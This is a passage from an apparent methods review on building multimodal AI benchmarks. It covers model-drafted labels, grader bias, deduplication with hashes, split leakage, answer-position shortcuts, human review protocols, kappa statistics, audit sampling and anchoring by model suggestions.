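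The answerability check in *MMOOC* has the same weakness, and two of its three judges, GPT-4o and o1, may also have been assessing their own questions. Those two models and the open model Qwen3.5-122B wrote the captions, questions and explanations for the benchmark's newly collected images. The human review that followed was a much stronger safeguard than a fourth model would have been, but it covered only the items that the panel had passed, so it could not recover good items that the panel had rejected. *ERGeoBench* had a separate vision-language model check the drafts before its creators did, partly to avoid having a model approve its own work.

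### Does a benchmark favour the model that drafted it?

A model that drafts the labels could gain an advantage on the benchmark, because the errors that reviewers miss match its own answers. Suppose it is right on 80% of questions and reviewers correct three-quarters of its mistakes, leaving 5% of the gold labels wrong. If it is later tested and gives the same answers, it scores 85%. An equally accurate model with independent errors gets 80% of the correctly labelled items and almost none of the others, so it scores about 76%. Close relatives of the drafting model would share some of the advantage, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

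Li, Shao and colleagues warn that a model's habitual way of phrasing wrong options can give a cue that models from its own family pick up more easily than others do, but they don't measure the effect. An experiment could measure it by having several models each write a benchmark from the same sources, then testing every model on every benchmark to see whether each does unusually well on the one it wrote.

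*MMOOC* allows a weaker comparison, because four of the models it scores also helped to build it. These are unweighted averages of its published scores, out of 100, over the categories of questions that the picture cannot answer and of those that it can:

| Model | Part in building the benchmark | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Drafting and checking | 52 | 76 |
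| GPT-4o | Drafting and checking | 44 | 76 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Drafting | 41 | 84 |
| o3 | Checking | 34 | 72 |
| Gemma-4-26B | None | 60 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 25 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 14 | 58 |

GPT-4o and o1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by wide margins despite being far older, as one would expect if the benchmark favours models whose judgement decided which items stayed in. But Gemma-4-26B had no part in building the benchmark and did best of all on the unanswerable questions. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller relative of the drafting model, scored 84 on the answerable ones, which could mean that the benchmark favours the drafting model's family or just that Qwen models are good at this. The scores are consistent with a drafting advantage but can't establish one, because models also differ in how readily they refuse to answer, and some of the questions came from people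 or from older benchmarks.

### When models also grade the answers

*MMOOC* graded the responses with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no part in drafting or checking and were not under test. On a sample of 2,000, they matched human graders 97% of the time on whether a model had refused and 89% on the quality of its reasoning. GPT-5.6 is from the same company as GPT-4o and o1, so the graders were different models but not all from different families.

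Models both draft the labels and grade the answers in 85 of the 358 surveyed benchmarks (23.7%), and in 28 of these they also filter the items. A grader from the same family as the drafting model may score answers higher when they sound like its own. Using different families, such as Claude for drafting and GPT-4o for grading, reduces that problem, but Li, Shao and colleagues point out that graders from any family may score long, neatly formatted answers higher. Human review of the items doesn't address these biases because it checks whether the questions are sound, not whether the grader is fair.

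Models grade answers in 40.3% of the benchmarks with model drafting and in 34.0% of the others. After adjusting for the type of benchmark, the odds of model grading are 1.41 times as high where a model helped with the drafting, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 2.23 (p = 0.14), so the data are compatible with both no link and a doubling of the odds. Even a clear link would only describe builders' habits. The survey did not test whether the 85 benchmarks produce biased scores.

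Li, Shao and colleagues propose a test that needs no new benchmarks. Researchers would take answers that models have already given to these 85 benchmarks and make two versions of each: a paraphrase with the same meaning, checked by a person, and a fluent copy with one visual fact changed. Graders from several families would then score all three without knowing which model wrote the original. A fair grader should give the paraphrase the same mark as the original and the altered copy a lower one.

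## What can automatic integrity checks catch?

Before anyone reviews the drafted items, software can check everything that doesn't require judging the answer. Li, Shao and colleagues recorded rule-based filtering in 38.3% of benchmarks, but that category combines file checks with the removal of near-identical pictures and unsafe content, so their survey doesn't show how many teams confirm that every image opens. Many probably do but don't think it worth reporting.

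### Files, fields and answers

The simplest test is whether each file exists and opens. Mylonas and Foti (2026) report results for about 23,000 images in *A Multimodal Dataset for Large Language Model Applications in the Energy Domain*. The dataset is meant for training and search rather than benchmarking, but its files can fail in the same ways. Every image from five of the six sources opened, but 1.2% of the 21,326 Wikipedia images (about 250) did not. While preparing the data, they had already discarded files that would not open, so the test is worth repeating on the finished release. They also checked for valid formats and a minimum size of 256 by 256 pixels, and 3.1% of the Wikipedia images were too small.

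Scripts can also check the fields in each record. In *Rethinking Multi-Image Re-Representation in Multi-Image Understanding*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) built MosaicBench, whose questions each come with one to five images. (It is unrelated to the *MOSAIC* conversations described earlier.) Their script checks that each record has as many images as it declares, that every listed file exists, and that the gold label matches a second copy stored elsewhere in the record. The second copy takes almost no effort to store and would expose a later step that changed one label but not the other.

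A record can have all its fields and still be useless. In Mylonas and Foti's tables on Europe's building stock, 67.4% of the values were missing, and in their tables of research projects, 3.3% of the links pointed to entries that did not exist.

For a multiple-choice item, a program should confirm that the gold letter is in range, that the options differ, and that the gold answer matches exactly one of them. It should first put the text into a standard form, or "15.0" will fail to match "15". Even then, an item that offers both "0.5" and "1/2" will pass, although it has two correct answers. The program should also check the answer's type. If the question asks for a number but the label is "7 cars", exact-match scoring will mark "7" wrong.

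Automatic checks can catch labels that contradict each other. In *M3R-Bench*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask models whether an advertisement or social media post contains a metaphor, what the metaphor describes and what it compares that thing to. If the first label is "No", the other two must be "None", so a program can find any contradictory labels in the 490 items without a metaphor.

### Checking answers that have a geometry

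Software can check more when the answer is a location or a movement. Zhang and colleagues took most of their gold labels from existing annotations or from edits made by their own program, so they could check each label by calculation. In the tumour questions, the correct window must contain the whole annotated lesion, and no other window may touch it. In questions about the lesion's centre, the correct point must be within 0.07 of the centre and the wrong points at least 0.2 away, where the image is 1 wide. In questions about which transformation maps one picture onto another, the program applies each option to the picture's four corners and measures how far they land from their correct positions. The error must be zero for the correct option and at least a set amount for the wrong ones.

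These tests also remove questions with more than one right answer. If a machine part looks the same after a quarter turn, its rotations can't be told apart, so the program checks that the rotated views look different. Four aerial tiles of plain farmland might fit together in several ways, so the program requires every wrong arrangement to show a clear break in brightness at the seams.

For some items, the team also recomputed the gold label directly from the source annotations. This catches bugs in the code that built the items, but not mistakes in the annotations themselves. If an annotator missed a car in a parking lot, both calculations give the same wrong count. A wrong label also passes every other check if it is correctly formatted.

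### Exact copies

A repeated item counts twice in the score. The standard way to find exact copies is a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Identical files always give the same number, and changing a single pixel gives an unrelated one. A program only has to look for repeated numbers, so the method works on millions of files. It misses copies of a picture that have been resized or saved again at a different quality.

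A perceptual hash changes little when the picture changes little. The simplest kind, the average hash, shrinks the picture to a tiny greyscale grid and records a 1 for each cell brighter than the average and a 0 for the rest. For example, a grid of four cells with brightness 200, 180, 60 and 40 has an average of 120, so its hash is 1100. A copy that is 20 levels brighter has cells of 220, 200, 80 and 60 and an average of 140, so its hash is still 1100. Real versions usually have 64 bits, and the number of bits that differ between two hashes measures how different the pictures are. The difference hash compares each cell with its neighbour instead of the average, and pHash compares the strengths of the picture's broad patterns of light and dark.

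The hash can miss small details. In a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image, each cell of an 8-by-8 grid covers 128 by 128 pixels, so a different digit on a price tag may leave the hash unchanged.

### Near copies: a worked case

Jiang and colleagues used both kinds of hash on image–text pairs from six existing collections:

1. They compared SHA-256 hashes of the images, and the texts after converting variant characters to a standard form, so that full-width "ＳＡＬＥ" matches "SALE".
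2. They ran all three perceptual hashes to draw up a broad list of image pairs that might be near copies.
3. They shrank the images in each pair to 256 by 256 greyscale pixels and compared them pixel by pixel. To count as near copies, two images needed a correlation of at least 0.98 and an average error of at most 0.06.
4. They compared the texts, which needed a similarity of at least 0.90. If neither item had any text, the image error had to be 0.05 or less.

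They removed an item only if both its image and its text met the rule. This took out one item from each of nine pairs, and they also discarded two unreadable images. The benchmark has 1,000 items and the training set from the same pool has 8,989, so the 11 removals were at most about 0.1% of the pool. They kept 160 repeated texts because the pictures differed, so a slogan reused on a new poster counted as a new item.

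Nine is a small number, given that four of the six collections share an author and might well share pictures. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many exact copies they removed, so most of the overlap may have gone at that step. The rule is also strict, and because it compares pictures pixel by pixel, it would probably miss a cropped copy. If the error is measured as a share of the range from black to white, evenly brightening a picture by a tenth of that range raises the error to 0.10 and leaves the correlation at 1, so the copy would stay in. The released files include the hashes, similarity scores and removal decisions, so others can see what a looser threshold would have removed.

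### When the threshold is too loose

A loose threshold deletes good items. Mylonas and Foti counted images as exact duplicates if their pHash values were identical, and as near-duplicates if the values were close:

| Source | Images | Identical pHash | Close pHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 21,326 | 11.0% | 7.2% |
| Building façades | 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wikimedia Commons | 386 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
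| Satellite tiles | 270 | 21.0% | 0.1% |
| Aerial photographs | 252 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Appliance energy labels | 103 | 0.0% | 51.0% |

Some of these figures can't be simple shares of the images, since 0.1% of 270 tiles is less than one tile, so they are best read as rough. Even so, the energy labels stand out. European labels share one layout and differ only in the efficiency class, model name and consumption figure, which mostly disappear when the image is shrunk. Most of the "near-duplicates" are probably labels for different appliances, and a question about yearly consumption would have a different answer for each. The matching satellite tiles could be the same tile downloaded twice or different stretches of featureless land, and comparing SHA-256 hashes would help to tell which.

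Text thresholds carry the same risk. "Which of these is a mammal?" and "Which of these is not a mammal?" have a similarity of 0.93 on a common measure (twice the number of matching characters, divided by the total in both). A program with a threshold of 0.90 would delete one of them if both came with the same picture, although they have opposite answers.

Some teams compare embeddings instead. Li, Shao and colleagues report that the chart benchmark CharXiv used SigLIP to remove near-identical charts, and they warn that strict thresholds discard useful near-miss pairs. The warning applies most obviously to MMVP, whose picture pairs have almost identical CLIP embeddings but are easy for people to tell apart. Removing near-duplicates with CLIP would delete the pairs MMVP is meant to test. MosaicBench's spot-the-difference task has the same problem, because each item shows two copies of a scene,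 saved at slightly different quality, with or without one small edit. A duplicate check there has to compare whole items, not single images.

A person could settle such cases, but only if a program first finds the pairs. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked by hand for suspected duplicates in *LENS*, a benchmark of everyday photographs from social media. Its images, about 3,400 in all, form 5.8 million possible pairs, too many for anyone to have compared them all.

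### Overlap between training and test items

Many datasets are divided into a training set and a test set, known as splits. If the same item appears in both, a model can answer it from memory. *FllumaOne* (Zhan, 2026) contains 100,000 generated computer-aided designs, each with eight rendered views, a program that draws the part and several other files. Of these designs, 80,000 are in the training set and 10,000 in the test set. No files were missing, and comparing hashes of the programs, construction steps and finished shapes revealed no exact duplicates.

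However, the designs all come from 53 templates that appear in every split, so a test bracket may differ from a training bracket only in its dimensions. A small language model trained on the 80,000 designs wrote programs for the test set, and 99.97% of them built successfully. Zhan acknowledges that this measures performance within the generator's range, not on new kinds of part. Testing on new kinds of part would require keeping whole templates out of training, which comparing hashes cannot do.

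Zhang and colleagues did separate their test and training data by source. They dropped any candidate for MosaicBench that shared an ID with a training example or came from the same video scene, microscope slide or source image as one. They also dropped images identical to a training image. For computer-drawn pictures and parking-lot photographs, they also dropped any whose 64-bit perceptual hash differed from a training image's by fewer than four bits.

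The benchmark lost four of its 32 task types, three because training examples had used all 56 drone video scenes and the fourth, mental rotation, because none of its pictures passed the image filter. The remaining 28 types have 20 items each. The team could have kept more types by choosing its test scenes before building the training set.

### Answer position and other shortcuts

A model that always picks option C should score no better than chance. Builders can check this by counting how often each letter is the correct answer. In 1,000 four-option items with random placement, each letter should be correct about 250 times, and a count outside roughly 223 to 277 suggests a fault. Zhang and colleagues balanced the answer positions in the 26 task types that have four options. Li, Shao and colleagues report that HR-Bench rotates its options so that favouring one letter gives no advantage.

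The order of the values can also reveal the answer. If the wrong options for a counting question are always one higher, one lower and two higher than the true count, the second-smallest option is always correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied where the true count ranks among the options.

They also wrote simple rules that choose an answer without using the images. One picks the option closest to the average of all the options. If the correct rotation is 30° and the wrong options, made by shifting it, are 18°, 26° and 41°, the average is 28.75° and the closest option is the correct one. Another picks the option furthest from the average. For questions about turning a page upright, the options always include one pair of angles 180° apart. If the correct angle always belonged to that pair, guessing between the two would be right half the time instead of a quarter. For questions about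 where a car can drive, one rule picks the lowest point in the picture and another picks the point nearest the middle, since the road ahead is often there.

Zhang and colleagues list these rules but not their scores. They describe redrawing options to defeat the averaging rules for only one task, which asks how a camera moved, and that task is one of the four they later dropped. They kept three task types that also offer transformation matrices as options, and at least two of these have wrong options made by altering the correct one.

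A rule's score on the finished benchmark would be weak evidence about a single task, because with 20 items a rule that only guesses gets eight (40%) or more right about one time in ten. The team had generated 400 examples of each type, and a score of 40% on those would be far above chance. Such rules can find only the shortcuts the builders thought of, whereas a blind run can find others.

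## How is human review organised, and how is its quality measured?

Whatever errors the automatic checks miss are left to human reviewers, and teams organise that review in several ways.

### How many people have to approve an item

With one reviewer per item, any error that person misses stays in the benchmark, so many teams add a second reader. In some teams, a primary annotator prepares the item and an auditor checks it. In others, two people label each item independently and a third settles disputes. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* describes a 2026 text dataset of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising. A senior validator decided whenever two annotators disagreed, and a small panel took the hardest cases.

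Double labelling can't catch mistakes that both annotators make. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of when AI systems should intervene on unsafe requests, therefore also used a model to check the labels. Two annotators agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 labels (85.5%), and the other 4,032 went to adjudication. Another 932 labels went to adjudication because the model's separate assessment differed from the one both annotators had agreed on. These were only 3.9% of the agreed labels, but they were the ones most likely to contain shared errors.

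A stricter rule keeps an item only if every reviewer accepts it. In *AQUA* (Jang and Kim, 2026), a dataset of ambiguous questions about photographs, two crowd workers judged each test item and both had to accept it. In *MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of spatial reasoning across several images, three reviewers who had written none of the questions examined all of them and removed any that were ambiguous, wrong or answerable from one image.

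These rules make different mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, that each reviewer misses a fifth of the faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, and that reviewers err independently:

| Rule | Readings needed | Faulty drafts kept | Good drafts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1,000 | 20 | 45 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disputes | about 2,120 | 10 | 7 |
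| Two reviewers, both must accept | 2,000 | 4 | 88 |
| Three reviewers, all must accept | 3,000 | 1 | 128 |

Requiring all reviewers to agree gives the cleanest labels but discards the most good items. Repairing rejected drafts keeps more of those items but takes more work. Real reviewers also miss some of the same faults, so the rules with several reviewers will let through more faults than the table shows.

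Some teams divide the review by skill. The questions in *TRIAD* (2026) combine text, a picture and a sound clip. One annotator checked the grammar and another checked the audio. Three annotators then went through every combination of missing media together, to confirm that at least two answers stayed possible until all three media were present. People who decide together may notice more, but their independent agreement on that step can't be measured.

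### Two protocols in detail

Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 science olympiad problems, with about three images each, for *OMIBench*. The answers came from the competitions, and a model drafted the worked solutions, which annotators then corrected or rewrote. Annotators needed competition experience, training to bronze-medal level, and at least 80% agreement with an expert on 30 test items.

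A primary annotator verified each problem and added its metadata. A "blinded" auditor then rated the final version on a five-point scale and flagged ambiguous wording, misleading images or wrong solutions. The blinding presumably hid the first annotator's identity or ratings, since the auditor had to see the solution to judge it. If the two disagreed on validity, or their ratings differed by two points or more, a senior expert read the full history and kept the original, adopted the auditor's revision or rewrote the problem. A flawed problem that both judged valid, with ratings of 4 and 3, would not reach the senior expert.

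Each week, senior reviewers also re-examined a random 5% of new and modified items, spread across problem types, difficulty levels and sources, without knowing who had annotated them. The team used the results to update the guidelines and retrain annotators. Chen, Luan and colleagues write that this let them estimate the remaining error rate, but their description of the protocol doesn't include that rate, only an agreement score of about 0.86.

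The 300 questions in *BrowseComp-V3* (2026) require an AI agent to search the web over several steps and combine text with pictures, so a reviewer can't confirm an answer just by looking at the item. The annotators therefore recorded their searches, page visits and image crops. Verifiers repeated the recorded steps and judged whether the reasoning was coherent, the evidence supported it and the answer was correct. They sent questions that failed back for revision. After a model filter removed easy questions, domain experts audited the final files for safety, privacy and factual accuracy.

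Replaying the annotator's steps is better than reading a question and finding it plausible, because it tests the evidence itself. But it shows only that one route leads to the gold answer, and a verifier who opens only the annotator's pages won't see another page that supports a different answer. The team reduced this risk by choosing stable facts and short, objective answers, but finding a rival answer would require someone to search without the annotator's record.

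In the human baseline, people with PhD-level expertise, a browser and up to 30 minutes per question reached the gold answer on 68% of questions. Some of the remaining 32% may have wrong gold answers, but the questions are so hard that nobody can tell how many. The team published no pass rate, agreement score or error rate for the verification itself.

A human baseline is more informative about label quality when the questions are easy for people. On *MMSI-Bench*, five evaluators who had not worked on the annotation averaged 97%. Unless they made the same mistakes as the question writers, at most about 3% of the gold labels can be wrong.

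### Who reviews, and what it costs

Crowd workers are the easiest reviewers to hire but need the most supervision. Jang and Kim used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and admitted only workers with more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. They planted fakes as 10% of the items and threw out all the work of anyone who accepted one. At that rate, a worker who accepts everything has only a 1% chance of seeing no fakes in 44 items. The Bangladesh team made 2% of its items tests, so the same worker would have to review 228 items before the chance of seeing no test item fell to 1%. But that team also had an entry test, and it retrained annotators who made mistakes instead of dropping them.

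Planted items mostly catch carelessness and are a weaker test of whether a worker can judge a difficult case, as another of Jang and Kim's tests suggests. In *AQUA*, the correct response is to answer directly, list the possibilities or ask which object the user means, depending on how ambiguous the question is. Three workers chose the best response to each of 200 test questions themselves. Their choice matched the gold label on 98 of the 100 less ambiguous questions, but on only 64 of the 100 more ambiguous ones. Two workers had already approved every one of those items. Jang and Kim attribute the gap to borderline cases, such as pictures with three or four candidate objects, where more than one response is reasonable. Reviewers may also lean towards an answer that is already on the screen.

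Reported figures for human labour cover different work, so they give only a rough idea of what review costs. *H2HMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory for conversations between people, took six undergraduates about 120 hours in total at $1 an hour, or roughly $120. Dual review for *OMIBench* cost $5 per problem, or about $6,500 for 1,300 problems. *MMSI-Bench* took six researchers over 300 hours for 1,000 questions, at least 18 minutes each, but they spent most of that time choosing images and writing.

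Some reviews need skills the benchmark's creators lack. *OMNILINGUAL-MSASR* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests transcription of conversations in six languages. Language experts corrected the machine-made transcripts, and a separate group of experts reviewed them. The creators then spot-checked a random subset, mainly the speaker labels and time stamps, because they didn't know all the languages well enough to check the words.

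### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who agree on 90% of items may be careful, or they may both be accepting nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose that two reviewers each accept or reject 2,000 drafts, and that each makes an independent mistake on 5% of them. The columns below differ only in how many drafts are faulty:

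| | Half the drafts faulty | 5% of the drafts faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 905 | 1,715 |
| Both reject | 905 | 95 |
| Only one rejects | 190 | 190 |
| Observed agreement | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.0% | 82.8% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.45 |

In the right-hand column, each reviewer accepts 1,810 drafts (90.5%) and rejects 9.5%. Two people giving random verdicts in those proportions would agree on 0.905² + 0.095² = 82.8% of drafts. The reviewers agree on 90.5%, so kappa is (0.905 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.45. They are exactly as accurate as in the left-hand column, but when one verdict dominates, chance agreement is so high that even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

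When most drafts are sound, a low kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers were poor, and readers need the count of each verdict to interpret it. In *Guarding with Judgment*, the annotators agreed on 90.1% of 4,231 comparisons of candidate answers, with a kappa of 0.80, so the two verdicts must have been about equally common.

Kappa also depends on the question and the sample. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) reports Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two annotators. It was 0.76 when people saw the whole item, but 0.56 when they saw only the visual evidence and 0.63 when they saw only the text, because it is harder to judge whether half an item is answerable. In *From Images to Tasks* (2026), two models tagged the abilities that 864 benchmark tasks require, and a third model settled the 500 cases where they differed. A person checked 71 of those disputes, in a sample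 weighted toward the sharpest ones, and agreed with the third model at a kappa of 0.58. The two original models had agreed at 0.68 across all 864 tasks. The human check was expected to give a lower kappa, since its sample contained only disputed cases.

### When people agree on the wrong answer

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed how teams build text datasets in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, and stress that high agreement doesn't guarantee good labels. Agreement shows that different people apply the instructions in the same way, but two people can agree perfectly on an error if the instructions are wrong, the image is too blurred or both lack the same knowledge. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their experts corrected time stamps only when these were obviously wrong. Two such experts would both leave a slightly wrong time stamp unchanged,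 and the error would not lower their kappa.

Kappa measures how far reviewers agree with one another, but some teams also treat it as evidence that reviewers agree with the model. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark of mismatches between sound and picture, used a model to choose which video segments to alter and how. Three people judged its choices on 200 segments and reached a kappa of 0.78, which the team took as a sign that the model's decisions match human judgement. The kappa would be just as high if all three had rejected the same choices. The share of choices they approved would be a better measure of that match.

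*Waste-Bench* (Ali and Khan, 2025), a set of questions about photographs of cluttered waste, also reports a kappa of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.83). Two domain experts independently labelled a random 1,000 question–answer pairs as correct, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. Ali and Khan call the agreement "substantial" on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale.

The number of pairs the experts labelled correct isn't reported, and it can't be calculated from kappa alone. If the experts used the three labels equally often, a kappa of 0.78 means they agreed on 85% of pairs and labelled only a third correct. If they labelled 95% of pairs correct and gave the rest one other label, the same kappa means they agreed on 98%. A rough calculation from the width of the confidence interval suggests that one label accounted for about four-fifths of the verdicts.

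That label was probably "correct", and the sample may have come from the drafts before the team removed about a sixth of them. If it came from the finished benchmark, roughly a fifth of the items would have had some error. Ali and Khan leave this unclear. They also give the same kappa and interval for a separate review of image captions, so one of the two reports may be a copying mistake.

### What a random sample can show

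The most direct way to measure label errors is to have competent people check a random sample of items and count the errors. The sample's error rate estimates the rate across all the items, with a margin of error that depends mainly on the sample's size.

The Wilson interval is a good way to work out that margin. If a share *p* of *n* items is wrong, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

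[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If reviewers find five errors in a sample of 100 items, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.7% to 9.3%, and it fails when the sample has no errors because its margin is then zero.

An error-free sample still leaves room for errors. If 1% of a large benchmark's labels were wrong, a random 300 items would all be correct with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 items without an error rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives this limit for any reasonably large sample. (The Wilson interval's upper end is slightly higher, at 1.3%, because it allows for error on both sides.)

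Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend an exact confidence interval that accounts for the size of the batch. For a batch of 1,000 with a true error rate of 5%, they find a margin of error of about 4 percentage points when 100 items are checked and 2.75 points when 200 are checked.

They also propose acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that requires fewer checks, for teams that only need to decide whether a batch is good enough. The team sets an acceptable error rate, such as 1%, and an unacceptable one, such as 3%, then accepts or rejects the whole batch based on a sample. In simulations on a text dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, using a fixed sample meant checking 585 sentences. Checking one sentence at a time and stopping as soon as the result was clear required 92 on average. Estimating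 the error rate to within one percentage point would have required at least 803.

If an audit of 300 items from a 5,000-item benchmark finds 15 errors, correcting those 15 leaves about 235 others among the 4,700 unchecked items. Reviewers can catch more of these by finding out what the 15 have in common and rechecking every similar item.

Small audits also support only modest claims. The weekly 5% samples for *OMIBench* would add up to about 65 problems if each of the 1,300 were eligible once. Even if none of them had errors, the true error rate could be as high as 4.5%. The guidelines also changed between samples, so the early samples don't describe the finished benchmark. For *MM-THEBench* (2026), which scores models' reasoning steps, people spent about 120 hours checking model-written steps. The team also audited a random 10% of the scoring rubrics and required that fewer than 30% of those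 break the annotation guidelines. A rubric that breaks the guidelines isn't necessarily wrong, but passing the audit shows little more than that most rubrics followed them.

### Checking every item and checking a sample

Checking every item removes errors, while checking a sample measures how many there are. Teams often do one but make a claim that only the other supports. *BrowseComp-V3* and *MMSI-Bench* had reviewers check every item, but this doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed. *H2HMem* measured agreement on 10% of its data, with a kappa of 0.83 for the images and 0.79 for the questions, and used these scores as evidence of consistency throughout the dataset. That is reasonable if the 10% was a random sample, but agreement doesn't directly measure accuracy.

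To measure what a full review missed, a team needs to have new reviewers check a random sample of the finished benchmark and to publish the number of errors they find. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych strongly recommend this after surveying 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. They rated the quality management in 30% of the papers as subpar. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues came across only a few papers that gave an error rate. Each gave a single number without an uncertainty interval, and those that had checked only a sample did not justify its size.

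## Does seeing the model's answer bias the person checking it?

When a model has drafted an item, reviewers usually see its answer before they form their own. Anchoring is the influence of that answer on their judgement. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the general effect in 1974, when they wrote that people rely too heavily on the first value they see.

Reviewers may agree with a model more often after seeing its answers because they are anchored or because the answers help them catch mistakes. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a bicycle behind a parked van. If the model lists the bicycle, the reviewer may look again and correctly add it. If the model lists a motorcycle instead and the reviewer accepts that without looking closely, agreement rises just as much, but the gold label is wrong. An experiment can tell these cases apart only if some people work without suggestions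 and the researchers have correct answers that came from neither the model nor the people it assisted.

Suggestions can also improve labels while anchoring the people who see them. For example, a reviewer might get 80% of items right alone and, with suggestions, keep 98% of the correct drafts but fix only half of the wrong ones. If 90% of the drafts are correct, 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50% = 93% of the final labels are right. If only 60% are correct, 79% of the final labels are right, slightly worse than working alone. Suggestions improve this reviewer's accuracy only when more than 62.5% of the drafts are correct, and GPT-4o's accuracy on irony in tweets was only slightly above that, at 66%.

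### Experiments with and without suggestions

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to assign topics from a list of 20 to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked through one interview alone and another with GPT-4's topics already marked. Agreement between expert and model, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. With suggestions, the experts also read 225 words a minute instead of 96.

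Individual results varied widely around the averages. One expert's kappa rose from 29% to 84% and another's only from 60% to 62%, though each expert's two figures come from different interviews. Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts, because nothing else had changed. But they had no independent answer key, so some of the rise could come from experts noticing topics they would otherwise have missed.

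An earlier stage of the study gives better evidence of anchoring. Two experts drew up topic lists from scratch, while two others started with GPT-4's list of 22. The first pair's combined list had 27 topics and the second pair's had 12, mostly because the second pair grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own. Each expert seems to have read a different interview, which may explain part of the gap. But five of the 20 topics on the final list agreed by all four experts were missing from GPT-4's list, including policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended. Someone checking a model's list of objects in a photograph could likewise correct the wrong entries they see without noticing that others are missing.

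*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers tagged 200 quotations from New York conversations about vaccine decisions, choosing from 20 tags such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's tags in a list, in a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

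When workers didn't see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the tags it had given. When they did, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on the display. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted those tags in advance. Assisted workers were no faster, though they also had to rate the suggestions, and they failed comprehension questions about as often as unassisted workers. Some tag totals also changed a lot. For example, the tag for people who based their decisions on data applied to four quotations in the unassisted labels and 19 when GPT-4's list was on the screen.

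There is no answer key here either. Agreement among the unassisted workers was only poor to moderate, so their majority vote is an unreliable standard, and a tag that most of them missed could still be right.

Annotators seem to have stayed more critical in a German experiment. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 social science students sort tweets about pandemic measures into four classes: unrelated, comment, support and refute. A control group of seven students saw no suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a small language model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The other seven also saw suggestions from this model, but it was retrained on each student's own labels during the second round. Each student labelled 200 tweets, including 60 with expert labels against which their answers could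 be checked.

On those 60 tweets, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% and 83% in the two assisted groups. But the suggestions could rarely have misled anyone, since they were right 97% and 94% of the time, probably because the tweets came from the model's own training data. Students in the 91% group must have rejected some correct suggestions, since 97% of the suggestions they saw were right.

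Wrong suggestions were much more common among the other tweets, because the model scored only 68% on expert-labelled tweets that it had not trained on. Students accepted 68% to 73% of all suggestions, and the rate did not rise as they got used to the model. Beck, Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the students kept thinking for themselves. The acceptance rate is consistent with that, but the new tweets had no answer key, so it is unclear whether the students rejected the right suggestions. The team also excluded a student who had accepted almost every suggestion in under a second each. This makes sense for building a dataset, but it leaves the most anchored student out of the analysis of bias.

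The fourth experiment, from *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), used video. Eighteen university volunteers divided 30 clips into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal, where abnormal meant a crime, accident or catastrophe. Six people worked on each clip, three of them with suggested segments. Each clip took an average of 146 seconds with suggestions and 190 seconds without.

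The assisted volunteers agreed with one another at 0.67 and the unassisted ones at 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The assisted group matched the consensus of all six annotators about as well as the unassisted group did (0.64 and 0.63). Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions did not distort anyone's judgement, but this doesn't follow, because half of the people behind the consensus had seen the suggestions. If all three accepted the same misplaced boundary, only one of the other three would have to agree for it to become the majority view. A fairer test would compare both groups with a consensus of unassisted annotators, which the team's released data should make possible.

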